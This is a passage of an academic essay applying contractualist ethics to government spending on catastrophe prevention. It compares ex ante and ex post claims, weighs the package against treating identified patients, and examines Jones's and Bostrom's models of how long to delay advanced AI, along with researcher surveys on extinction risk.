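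Some taxpayers will doubt the estimated benefit. One who thinks the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, instead of 1 in 1,000, will value her share at about $196 and resent a bill for $1,212. Steuwer argues that contractualists should discount complaints by the objective risk, not by the risk given somebody's evidence. On that view, whether the package is a good deal for her depends on the real chances, which nobody knows in the case of AI, and not on her doubt or Shulman and Thornley's confidence.

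A contractualist who goes by the evidence has to ask whether it is reasonable for a taxpayer to doubt that she gains more than she pays. If she rejected a vaccine that had passed large trials, an official could show her the results. For the AI items, he could show her only some experts' judgement, and she could name other experts who disagree. So he can't simply tell her that she gains without realizing it.

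In principle the winners could compensate the losers, as in the town where half the residents lost $400 each. But the tax office can't observe anyone's VSL, and if it asked, people would have a strong incentive to say they weren't worried about pandemics.

### When some people lose anyway

No tax that a real government could collect will leave every American better off. What should a contractualist say to the ones who lose?

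Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, asks the same question about environmental rules. He imagines a regulation that lets businesses expose a million people to a 1-in-500,000 risk of fatal cancer. About two of them will die. But if all million are in the same position, and each can expect the industry to benefit her more than the risk harms her, none of them can reasonably object in advance. Contractualism and cost-benefit analysis then lead to the same conclusion. Their conclusions differ when some people are likely to lose overall. Morgan-Knapp suspects he would be one of them if his area allowed fracking, because he would face a health risk and his property is too small for a gas company to pay him for drilling rights.

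Giving every likely loser a veto leads to absurd results, because hardly any industry is good for everyone. Morgan-Knapp says he would be worse off if the same veto stopped all large-scale energy extraction. To avoid this problem, he considers the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's proposal to judge whole social practices of risk-taking instead of single risks. Under this proposal, a risk to someone is acceptable if, among other conditions, it belongs to a practice that works to her advantage and keeps seeking justice. Morgan-Knapp objects that it isn't clear how much concern for justice is enough.

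Similarly, the government could ask taxpayers to judge the budget as a whole. A 75-year-old who loses on the catastrophe package may gain far more from Medicare, which younger taxpayers help to fund. That's a fair point, but the same argument could be used to defend almost any item in a generous budget, even a useless one.

A veto also ignores the people who lose if the government does nothing. If the government rejects the package, a child who would have been safer has a complaint too. Since someone has a complaint whatever the government decides, a contractualist needs to compare complaints, and pairwise comparison does this without adding them up.

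Someone who pays her share and gets nothing for it loses $1,212, about 1.4 percent of a year's GDP per person, or five days' income. A proportional tax would keep the loss near five days' income for rich and poor alike. A child who will have 60 years left at the end of the decade pays none of the tax, and cutting her risk of death by 0.055 percentage points gives her about 12 more days of life on average. Valued as before and discounted for ten years, those days are worth about $2,670. The child's claim is stronger than the taxpayer's, so the programme should go ahead, and this would be true even if they were the only two people in the country.

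On the cautious figures, the reduction in an average taxpayer's risk of death is worth only about $750 more to her than her share of the cost. That is less than the $1,212 that somebody else loses without any benefit. The argument therefore depends on people with more than the average amount at stake, such as children. If catastrophic risk fell by 0.5 percentage points, the average taxpayer's net gain would be about $8,600, and her claim alone would be enough.

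This weaker version does let one person's gain justify another person's loss. Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011), argues that ordinary risky conduct can be regulated only by allowing such trade-offs, and that numbers must count in them, so that small benefits to many people can justify a risk of serious harm to one. The tax doesn't need that kind of trade-off, because the people at risk of serious harm are the ones the package protects, and the losers lose only a modest sum of money.

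### Frick's three vaccines

The reply assumes that a person has a claim to better prospects, however things turn out for her. The philosopher Johann Frick defends this assumption in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Rüger sets out the defence in detail in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), then argues against it.

A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and there are three vaccines to choose from. The first saves every child's life, but the virus will still permanently paralyze one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying, independently of the others. The third fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for the other 1,000, whom we can already identify by a genetic trait they share.

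Frick rejects the third vaccine because each of the 1,000 named children could object that it leaves her to certain death, when another vaccine would do no child worse harm than paralyzing a leg. An ex post contractualist will reject the second vaccine for the same reason. About 1,000 children will die if we use it, and although nobody knows which, they will have a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralyzed leg. The ex post contractualist therefore chooses the first vaccine, which leaves a million children without the use of a leg.

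Frick thinks this is a mistake, and he explains why by considering one child at a time. Suppose Ann were the only patient. If full health is worth 10, death 0 and life with one paralyzed leg 8, the first vaccine gives her 8 for certain and the second gives her an expected 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second. The same is true of each of the other children. If we choose the second vaccine, we can tell every family, including those whose child dies, that we did what was best for their child given what we knew, which we couldn't tell any family if we chose the first.

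This argument relies on the ex ante Pareto principle, under which we should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected well-being than every other option does. Rüger finds the argument "very seductive" but thinks contractualists should reject it. Scanlon's original theory judged claims ex post, but he has since changed his position and credited Frick's work. The dispute is still open. Steuwer lists Frick, Aaron James, Stephen John and Rahul Kumar on the ex ante side, and Rüger, Otsuka, Marc Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve on the other.

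The catastrophe package is easier to justify than the vaccine choice. Frick has to defend a choice after which about a thousand children die. If the government taxes people for the package and no catastrophe was coming, at worst they have paid for protection they didn't need.

The number of people still matters in both cases, in a way that a contractualist can accept. If only 33 million people shared the cost of the package, each would owe about $12,120, and it would be a bad purchase for almost all of them. Splitting the cost with the other 297 million people makes the package worth buying because each person owes less, and nobody has to add up their claims. Frick calls this kind of reasoning "counting the numbers without aggregating".

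Rüger distrusts this reply. In his main example, a villain has put each of 26 hostages in a glass box. One box is made of ordinary glass and the other 25 of heavy glass, and you must tell him which kind to shoot at. If he shoots at the ordinary box, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the other 25, the heavy glass will stop the bullets, but the people inside will be slightly disfigured for life. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, so each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box. If full health counts as 10, disfigurement as 9.5 and death as 0, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. As far as anyone can tell, shooting at the ordinary box is now in every hostage's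 interest, even though it will kill one of them.

Rüger thinks painting the boxes can't make that much difference. He also points out that the verdict depends on how many people are in the heavy boxes, even though that number doesn't affect how badly any one of them would be hurt. To him, this looks like the aggregation that contractualists set out to avoid.

In Rüger's example of the villain's boxes, one person dies so that 25 others can avoid a minor injury. A tax for the package is quite different, because many people bear a minor cost so that nobody dies. Someone could share Rüger's view of the hostages and still think it reasonable to make people pay for protection that is worth more to each of them than the price.

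### Two missiles

Other critics of the ex ante view object to its implications when people's interests conflict. A reader of Rethink Priorities' post on contractualism and malaria nets imagined two missiles circling the earth. One will certainly kill Bob, who is alone in a large field. The other will kill 1,000 people somewhere in the world's big cities, but nobody can tell which ones. We can shoot down only one missile.

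Say that 100 million people live in those cities. Each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being killed, while Bob is certain to die. If we compare claims by each person's prospects, Bob's is far stronger than any city dweller's, so we should save him and let 1,000 people die. The reader thought this obviously wrong, and added that we could raise the number of victims to a billion. Unlike a catastrophe that probably won't happen, the second missile is sure to kill, so the decision-maker can't tell himself that saving Bob will probably harm nobody else.

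Frick accepts a milder version of this conclusion. Jones, this time a miner, is trapped underground and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money would reduce the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3 percent to 1 percent, which would save two of them on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because Jones has a stronger claim than any other miner. Frick thinks that ex post contractualists have to let Jones die to save two others. Rüger replies that two is only the average number of extra deaths. There is about a 60 percent chance of two or more, and an ex post contractualist can take that into account and may still rescue Jones.

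With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average. Frick concedes that at some number of expected deaths we should let Jones die, and that ex ante contractualism "goes too far" here. He therefore supplements it with a different kind of principle, one that considers the much greater loss of life. Rüger objects that this leaves the theory worth little, because its defenders can appeal to the other principle whenever they dislike a result. He adds that ex post contractualists could do the same.

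Health officials face a version of this choice. In *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, Frick examines whether there are moral grounds for treating people who already have AIDS when prevention might save more lives. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) finds that ex ante contractualism matches our intuitions in many choices between helping the greater number and helping those most at risk. But he doubts that it can match all of them, and concludes that it may identify something important without being a complete ethics of risk.

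The taxpayer reply needs little more than that. The missile example counts against letting each person's prospects settle every conflict, however many people die as a result, but not against buying something that improves everyone's prospects. Suppose there were only the second missile, and everyone in the cities could pay a few dollars to have it shot down. Our view of Bob's case would be a very odd reason to refuse.

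The weaker version is more vulnerable because it does use individual prospects to settle a conflict. But the person who loses that conflict loses five days' income, not his life. The example loses most of its force if Bob is replaced with somebody who has to pay $1,212.

### Why a shared risk makes the dispute matter less

Suppose that Rüger is right and claims should be judged ex post. Does the taxpayer reply fail?

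The ex ante and ex post methods give similar answers when one event would kill most people. An American's ex ante claim to the package is about 0.055 percent as strong as a claim to be saved from certain death, and the ex post claim of someone who would die in the catastrophe is 0.1 percent as strong. The ex ante figure is lower only because it includes the American's four-in-nine chance of surviving the catastrophe.

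The ex post claim is therefore 1.8 times as strong as the ex ante claim. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the two would be equal. For the Californians under the roulette wheel, the ex post claim is 40 million times as strong. In Curran's example, exactly one of a million people will die of a disease unless they all take a pill that causes nausea. Each of them would sensibly accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to avoid the nausea, so ex ante there are a million claims against the pill and none in favour. Ex post, one person has a claim to be saved from certain death, which is a million times stronger than any individual's claim to be rid of the risk and easily outweighs anyone's nausea. The choice between the two methods therefore determines whether people should take the pill, but it makes little difference for the package.

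The small difference favors the package. At $7 million a life, the ex post claim is worth $7,000, or about $3,560 after discounting, compared with about $1,960 for the ex ante claim. Both claims exceed $1,212. The break-even VSL falls from about $4.3 million to about $2.4 million. An ex post contractualist may not want to use a VSL, since it comes from people's choices about their own small risks. But if she thinks those choices understate how bad death is, she has a further reason to fund the package. We discount the taxpayer's complaint against paying by only 0.1 percent, because in 999 of 1,000 worlds her money buys her no protection from a global catastrophe.

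Some contractualists might refuse to discount an ex post claim at all. They would support the package even more strongly, but they would also have to ban the flights over Curran's island.

The ex ante and ex post methods nearly agree when a disaster would kill nearly everyone, as in the worst outcomes that people fear from AI. If a pandemic instead killed 1 American in 300, a victim's ex post claim would be 300 times as strong as an average person's ex ante claim, and the choice of method would matter.

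Curran found these same heavily discounted claims too weak to compete with a dying patient's, but here they compete with a taxpayer's claim to keep $1,212. A claim one-thousandth as strong as a claim to be saved from death can easily be weaker than the patient's and still be stronger than the taxpayer's.

### What Curran leaves open

Curran leaves room for this reply. She says her objections apply to arguments from beneficence, which tell us to help other people, and don't count against any prudential reasons we might have, meaning reasons of self-interest. A taxpayer who wants the package because it makes her safer has a prudential reason, and that reason doesn't depend on adding her claim to her neighbours' claims.

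That is a reason for her to vote for a tax that everyone pays, but not to contribute on her own. If her $1,212 alone bought a proportionate share of the risk reduction, it would lower her own chance of dying by less than 2 in a trillion. But the tax also takes money from people who would have voted against it. Self-interest can't justify it to the opponents who actually lose, so the government needs a moral argument to offer them, such as the comparison between the pensioner's money and the child's risk.

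For the people who do gain, Curran accepts something close to the principle the government needs. She objects to judging claims ex post partly because doing so violates the ex ante Pareto principle, which she calls "extremely plausible". That principle would require the government to go ahead if the package and its taxes improved everybody's prospects and the only alternative were to do nothing.

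But the ex ante Pareto principle applies only if the package gives every person better prospects than every other option, and a government with $400 billion to spend always has other options. A patient who will die without a treatment has better prospects if the government spends the money on that treatment instead, so the principle does not determine whether to fund the package or treat her.

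## When the cost falls on people with more to lose

A cost-benefit analyst can score the $400 billion package without knowing what the government would otherwise do with the money, but a contractualist needs to know because she has to identify whose claims the package competes with. If Congress would otherwise return the money, each person who loses out loses about $1,212, and a child's stake in the package can outweigh that. If the money would otherwise save dying people, each person who loses out has a whole life at stake.

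Some alternatives to the package look easy to judge. Suppose the same money would pay for safer roads that cut everyone's chance of dying in a crash by 1 in 10,000 over the decade. The package cuts each American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800. People have the same kind of claim to either policy, because both lower their risk of death. The package lowers that risk more for everyone, so nobody's prospects are better with the roads.

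Judging ex post gives a different answer. Crashes kill people more or less independently, so safer roads would almost certainly save about 33,000 lives, while the package would most likely save nobody from a global catastrophe. An ex post contractualist discounts the claims of the package's beneficiaries by 99.9 percent, so she would choose the roads. Awkwardly, she would still choose them if they saved only a hundred people, even though every American would then give up a 1-in-1,800 improvement in her chances of survival for an improvement of about 1 in 3 million. The ex ante and ex post methods nearly agree when the package competes with a tax cut, but they disagree when it competes with something that is sure to save a few people.

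### Twenty thousand patients

In a hypothetical case, $400 billion would buy either the package or treatment for 20,000 patients whom doctors have already identified. They will die soon without the treatment and live normal lives with it.

At the lowest official VSL of $7 million, a cost-benefit analyst values the patients' lives at $140 billion. She chooses the package, which is worth $517 billion on the cautious figures. Someone using pairwise comparison would choose the patients, because treatment raises each patient's chance of survival by almost 100 percentage points, while the package raises the average American's by 0.055 points. They would choose the same way even if the $400 billion could treat only one patient.

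The treatment costs $20 million a patient. If it cost less than about $5.4 million, the money could treat more than about 74,000 people, and the analyst would choose the patients too. If the package removes 0.5 percentage points of catastrophic risk instead of 0.1, she would choose them only if treatment cost less than about $1.1 million each. Both methods would therefore choose patients who each need a $200,000 operation. They disagree only when saving each person is extremely expensive.

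These patients' claims may not compete with the package, since a rich country could raise $800 billion and do both, at about $2,424 per American. But there may always be another patient whom $20 million would save, and each such treatment costs the average American six cents. Under pairwise comparison, the government should keep paying until the next tax increase would do somebody nearly as much harm as death. No country runs its budget that way. Anyone who thinks a health service may sometimes refuse a $20 million treatment has to justify the refusal without adding up six cents from each of 330 million people.

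One possible reason is that people would choose such a limit for themselves before they knew whether they would fall ill.

### Before anyone knows who is ill

A year earlier, the disease could still strike anyone. With 20,000 future patients among 330 million Americans, each person has, on average, a 1-in-16,500 chance of needing the treatment. The package gives each person a 1-in-1,800 gain, about nine times as large. If people care only about their own survival, everyone would choose the package except those whose chance of getting the disease is more than nine times the average.

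Then the test results arrive.

| Method | Before the diagnoses | After the diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | package | package |
| Pairwise comparison, ex ante | package | patients |
| Pairwise comparison, ex post | patients | patients |

Ex post comparison is at least consistent. Somebody was always going to die of the disease, so that person's claim had its full strength even before anyone knew who she was. But following it means overruling every one of the people it is meant to protect, a year before any of them is ill.

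A patient could argue that learning the names should change the decision, because her stake is no longer 1 in 16,500. It's little comfort to her that she would have agreed to the package last year if someone had asked. Frick defended the risky vaccine on the grounds that officials could tell every family they had done what was best for their child, given what they knew. An official who knows this patient's name and still buys the package can't tell her it was best for her.

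On the other hand, a government that reverses itself after every diagnosis will never keep the package, because doctors in a large country make new diagnoses every week. People who live under that government get the 1-in-16,500 benefit when they could have had the 1-in-1,800 one. The reversal also gives officials who favor the package a reason to cancel the screening and stay ignorant, which is the same problem that Broome's sealed box raises. The case also illustrates Francis's objection about identified people, because the verdict on 181,500 expected lives flips when only the doctors' knowledge has changed.

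The case for sticking with the package is strongest if the government announced its choice while everyone was still at risk. The package is then like an insurance plan that leaves out a very expensive treatment in return for better cover elsewhere. A member who turns out to need the treatment is unlucky, but the plan gave her good terms. This argument is weaker if nobody agreed to anything, and weaker still for someone born with the disease. She never had a 1-in-16,500 chance of being ill, except in a thought experiment where she doesn't know her own genes.

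### Is a 1-in-1,800 claim relevant to a death?

A partial aggregationist has another way to choose the package after the diagnoses. If each American's claim is relevant to a patient's, she may add up all 330 million of them, which total about nine times the patients' claims. Curran has argued that a 1-in-2-million claim is not relevant to a claim against certain death. Each American's claim here is 1,100 times as strong as that, so Curran's conclusion doesn't automatically apply.

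Under the principle Voorhoeve proposed in 2014, only relevant claims count. Under his later test of relevance, a weaker claim is irrelevant if the person who has it would have to give way to a stranger with the stronger claim, even while being as selfish as morality permits. In that case there is no real conflict between the two people, and the weaker claim doesn't count, however many people have the same claim.

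Voorhoeve limits this account to choices with certain outcomes and to harms that arise naturally. An AI disaster is neither certain nor natural. Curran's sacrifice test extends the account to risk, but it gives two answers about the package, depending on how one describes the claim.

The claim looks relevant when the case is described as a risk. To save the stranger, you would have to accept a 1-in-1,800 chance of dying. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the yearly death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at 0.05 to 0.08 percent, so the rescue would expose you to about a year's worth of a young person's risk at once. Many people would think you may decline. Similarly, hardly anyone thinks we must give a kidney to a stranger, but that example doesn't isolate the risk, because donors also accept pain and the loss of an organ.

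The claim looks irrelevant when described as an expected loss of life. For someone with 44 years left, 0.055 percent comes to about nine days. If you could save a stranger by dying nine days earlier at the end of a long life, refusing would be hard to justify. The package's 330 million claims would then not count, and a single patient's claim would take priority.

Curran measures ex ante claims by expected well-being, which favors the second description. But the citizen faces a small chance of losing everything, and people may reasonably treat that differently from a loss of nine days. So her claim is a borderline case that a partial aggregationist could decide either way, unlike the claims in Curran's example.

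Even if the claims are relevant, helping the patients might still be better than funding the package. Voorhoeve gives extra weight to the claims of the badly off, and nobody is worse off than the patients. Helping them is better if this extra weight makes a unit of benefit to a patient count more than nine times as much as a unit to the average American. On the discounted figures for Americans now alive, a factor of about 3.7 would be enough.

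Whether a claim is relevant also depends on the other options available. Suppose a 1-in-1,800 risk of death is relevant to paraplegia but not to certain death. Given a choice between the package and preventing 1,000 cases of paraplegia, the government adds up the small risks and buys the package. Now add the option of saving one dying patient. The package's claims no longer count, because they aren't relevant to a death. The paraplegia claims still count and together outweigh the single death, so the government prevents the paraplegias. Adding an option the government doesn't take has changed its choice between the other two. Voorhoeve defends his principle against the charge that this sort of dependence is implausible, but it is a serious matter for a national budget, because the money could always be used to save someone close to death. The package would lose to almost any alternative unless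 officials left out the options they didn't intend to fund.

### Four hundred votes

Legislatures don't usually approve a decade of spending at once. Suppose Congress divides the package into 40 items and votes on each one every year for ten years. That makes 400 votes on $1 billion each. If the benefits divide evenly, each vote lowers an American's risk of death by about 1.4 in a million, which is only about three times the reduction in Curran's example.

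The alternative in each vote is to treat 50 patients. Splitting the money reduces the number of patients in each vote but doesn't weaken their claims, since each still faces certain death. A partial aggregationist who thought 1 in 1,800 was relevant to a death may well think 1.4 in a million is not. She will then choose the patients in all 400 votes, treating all 20,000 and buying none of the package, even though she would have rejected that outcome in a single vote.

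A cost-benefit analyst doesn't have this problem. She compares about 454 expected lives with 50 in each vote, and 181,500 with 20,000 in the whole, and gets the same answer. (Strict pairwise comparison gives the same answer each time as well, but for the patients.)

The natural solution is to add up each person's gains from all 400 votes before comparing that person with anyone else. This is compatible with the separateness of persons, because the same person receives all 400 reductions. Scanlon's theory also supports this, because it is about which principles people could reasonably reject, and a principle about catastrophe spending would cover all the votes together.

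But there has to be a limit on what goes into the bundle. Over her lifetime a citizen also benefits from clean water, food inspection and flood walls, each of which removes a little risk. Added together, these benefits may amount to years of life, a claim relevant to almost any competing claim. AI research would pass too if it were in the same bundle, whether or not it works. The obvious limit is to bundle only measures that need each other, such as the two halves of a pathogen observatory that would detect nothing if Congress funded only one of them. Parts of the package could still be bundled under this rule, but AI research could not be bundled with protective masks. The AI items, at $10 billion, might therefore have to be justified by a separate claim far weaker than 1 in 1,800.

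### Patients whom faster progress would have saved

The AI items in the package fund research, which doesn't change the pace of AI development. A government could also reduce the danger by slowing development. This might cost taxpayers very little, but if advanced AI would speed up medical progress, some people will die waiting for cures that would otherwise have come in time.

The thought experiment that weighs growth of 10 percent a year against a one-time chance of extinction comes from *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). The 2023 draft, *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that growth would otherwise be 2 percent. In its calculations, the largest acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and on whether AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

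| Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Acceptable risk, growth only | Acceptable risk, growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About half | 35% | 57% |
| A quarter | 4.9% | 29% |
| An eighth | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The last two rows show how much medicine matters to people who don't care much about getting richer. For example, if a person discounts her future by 1 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance of dying each year, her remaining life is worth 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01), or 50 good years. If AI halves her risk of dying, that rises to 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.005), or about 67. She should accept any chance of immediate death below 1 − 50/67, or about 25 percent, in exchange. Extra wealth raises that limit only a little. As Jones puts it, longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", so their relative value doesn't change as people grow rich.

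Jones writes his model for a whole society, including people not yet born, but a present-generation argument can use it because the calculation also works for one living person. One limitation is that the model ignores whether people's risks are correlated. It treats a 10 percent chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person has a 10 percent chance of dying either way. Jones notes that many people think the two are not equivalent, and that this could justify accepting less risk.

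*The AI Dilemma* compares using AI with never using it. Houlden's 2024 extension adds a six-month pause for safety work, which lowers the yearly risk of extinction from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause was worthwhile only if extra consumption kept its value fairly well and either society discounted the future lightly or the risk fell to 0.9 percent. In the other cases, the delay in growth cost more than the safety was worth, even though that cost included only lost income and not patients lost to the delay.

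### How long should living people wait?

Bostrom considers only people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 is roughly 40. The limit is this high because he assumes people would live so long after AI. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

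Bostrom doesn't think we should accept a 97 percent risk, because waiting can make the launch safer. In his model, waiting another year is worthwhile if safety work raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the share of people who die in the meantime, which he takes to be 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, an improvement of 10 percent. By the time the risk is down to 20 percent, another year would raise the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent. That 2.5 percent improvement only matches the share of people who die, so the waiting should stop. Reaching that point takes nearly nine years, which fits Bostrom's finding that the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years unless the risk is very high and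 safety work is slow.

An annual death rate of 2.5 percent is too high for delays of this length. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of a world population of 8 billion. Bostrom gets the larger number by turning a 40-year life expectancy into the same 1-in-40 chance of death each year for everyone, children and grandparents alike. With the real death rate, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk fell to about 7 percent, which takes about 18 years in the same example. The right wait is somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. So even if only living people count, and even if superintelligence would let them live for centuries, the case for hurrying is weaker than the model suggests.

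In Bostrom's more detailed models, discounting future years at 3 percent generally lengthens the wait, and so does people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already expect. A better quality of life after AI shortens it. In many of the scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. Bostrom says that none of this is a policy recommendation, and he lists ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less scrupulous developers. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote it in favor of acceleration anyway. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view.

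### Whose claim against delay is strongest?

An average doesn't show that patients and everyone else disagree about when to launch. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch, other things equal, because they have less to lose and are less able to wait. He adds that giving priority to the worse off, as many welfare economists do, shortens the best delay further.

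That depends partly on how badly off one thinks old people are. Bostrom rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. If that view were right, the young would have stronger claims and the best delay would be significantly longer. But people may see little value in extreme old age because it now comes with illness and loneliness, which the imagined cures would remove. Even under present conditions, more than two-thirds of the hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

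Pairwise comparison gives the patients even more weight than Bostrom does. Suppose that AI launched today would have an 80 percent chance of curing everyone and a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and that a year's delay would improve the odds to 82 and 18. If we wait, someone who is certain to die within the year loses an 80 percent chance of survival, while everyone else's chance rises by 2 percentage points. Her claim is 40 times as strong as any of theirs, so strict pairwise comparison favors launching now. Adding up the claims favors waiting, because the delay would lose about 50 million expected lives among the dying and save about 159 million among everyone else. The pairwise comparison that a critic uses to oppose spending on AI safety can therefore also favor launching AI sooner.

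Partial aggregation handles this case better. A healthy person may surely refuse to take a 2 percent risk of death, even to save a stranger, since that is about thirty times a healthy 20-year-old's risk of dying in a year. The healthy people's claims are therefore relevant and can be added together.

The example also exaggerates the patients' claims by unrealistically assuming that cures arrive on the day of the launch. New treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach hospitals. If that takes five years, the people who die because of a one-year delay are those the cures would have saved in the sixth year, and nobody can identify them today. For an old man with a 5 percent chance of dying in that year, waiting lowers the chance of living to benefit from the cures from 80 percent to about 77.9 percent. For a healthy 20-year-old, waiting raises it from 80 percent to about 81.9 percent.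 Their claims are almost equally strong, and there are far more people like the 20-year-old than like the old man.

Bostrom's surgery comparison also leaves out that a heart patient chooses to risk her own life, whereas a launch risks everyone's, including the lives of people who were perfectly well. We wouldn't normally let someone have an operation that carried a 20 percent chance of killing her neighbours. The patients can reply that a government that slows AI is stopping somebody else from developing their treatment, which goes further than declining to pay for it. Both arguments have some force, and a calculation of expected years includes neither. Age doesn't determine what people want, either. The mathematician Olle Häggström, writing at 58 in *Full speed ahead*, says he fears dying in an AI catastrophe before he is 65, and calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

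How much the patients lose also depends on what the government slows. If specialized medical systems can find the cures, officials could restrict the most dangerous general systems and leave medical research alone. Bostrom notes that effective anti-aging treatments from these specialized systems would justify a much longer wait, since most people now alive could then expect to survive it.

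## How much risk a programme would have to remove

Shulman and Thornley estimate that the package would reduce catastrophic risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. A cost-benefit analyst needs this figure to work out the total benefit, and a contractualist needs it to work out how strong a claim each American has. Shulman and Thornley support the estimate with a thought experiment and no data, so it helps to calculate the smallest reduction that would still make the package worth its price.

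### Break-even points

On the cautious figures, a 0.1-point reduction is worth $646 billion, and the benefit shrinks in proportion to the reduction. A $400 billion package therefore breaks even at 400 ÷ 646 × 0.1, or about 0.062 points. If only Americans alive today count, the 0.1 points are worth $517 billion and the break-even reduction rises to about 0.077 points. The package would have to prevent a global catastrophe in about 1 of every 1,300 worlds like ours. Shulman and Thornley claim it would do so in at least 1 in 1,000, which leaves a thin margin. The margin is wider with less cautious inputs. At the current official VSL of $14.2 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, a reduction of about 0.026 points would be enough.

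The AI items cost at most $10 billion, so they have a much lower bar. They break even at about 0.0016 points, or 0.0019 counting only people alive today, which is about 1 world in 52,000. For a single person, the break-even reduction in her own risk of death is

her share of the cost × 1.07¹⁰ ÷ VSL

Her share of $10 billion is about $30. If her life is valued at $7 million, the programme has to cut her risk of dying by only 1 in 117,000 to justify that cost, or by 1 in 94,000 with the adjustment for people alive today. A reduction of that size would give someone with 44 years left an average of three or four more hours of life.

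A cheap programme can therefore pass a cost-benefit test while giving each person a very weak claim. One that cost a cent per American would pass if it lowered everybody's risk by about 1 in 360 million. The taxpayer has little reason to mind, because she pays less when she benefits less. A dying patient whose treatment competes for the same money has more reason to mind, because the claims against hers are only a sixty-fifth as strong as the 1-in-1,800 claims that were already borderline. For the AI items by themselves to give every American a 1-in-1,800 claim, they would have to remove the whole 0.1 points, more than 50 times what they need to pass the test.

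### How large is the risk from AI?

The amount of risk a programme can remove is limited by how much risk exists. Shulman and Thornley take their figures from Ord, who puts the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10 percent. His estimate combines a 50 percent chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 with a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe if it does. Combined with 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war, the total risk is at least 17 percent. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85 percent per decade, and the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

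AI accounts for about 1.05 percentage points of this risk per decade. If we count only the benefits to people alive today, the $10 billion programme would have to remove about 0.2 percent of the AI risk, or one part in 540, to pay for itself.

Few people think the risk from AI is spread evenly over a century. Shulman and Thornley expect human-level AI sooner than Ord does, but note that "crunch time" may be more than a decade away. Suppose that 8 of Ord's 10 percentage points of risk fall within the next 20 years. The risk is then about 4 percent per decade, and removing 0.05 percent of it would be enough. If the catastrophe that the research prevented would have come 20 years later than the calculation assumes, discounting at 7 percent would cut the benefit by almost three-quarters, and many of the people counted today would have died by then.

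Researchers answering the AI Impacts surveys have brought forward the year by which they give even odds that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). But their answer to a similar-sounding question, about when every occupation will be automated, was 2098. The difference matters for a present-generation argument because most of today's adults will be dead by 2098.

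### What researchers say

The latest AI Impacts survey, published in September 2026, was conducted in December 2024 among authors at leading AI conferences and journals. Asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", they gave a median of 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and a mean of 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

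These numbers can't go directly into the break-even calculation. Disempowerment might leave most people alive, so a VSL may be the wrong way to price it, and the general question doesn't specify a time period. Only about 10 percent of nearly 20,000 researchers replied, and those at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because the companies now publish less. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, says that framing, overconfidence and other biases could have affected the 2023 round. He also quotes critics who complain that people already worried about existential risk wrote the questions.

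Other surveys seem to disagree about how worried researchers are. Only 3 percent of the researchers in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* named existential risk as their greatest worry. That is compatible with a median of 10 percent, because a person can take a risk seriously and still worry more about misinformation or jobs. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. In the AI Impacts round, 34 percent preferred a slower pace and 34 percent a faster one. Opinion may have shifted since 2024, or the two surveys may have reached different people.

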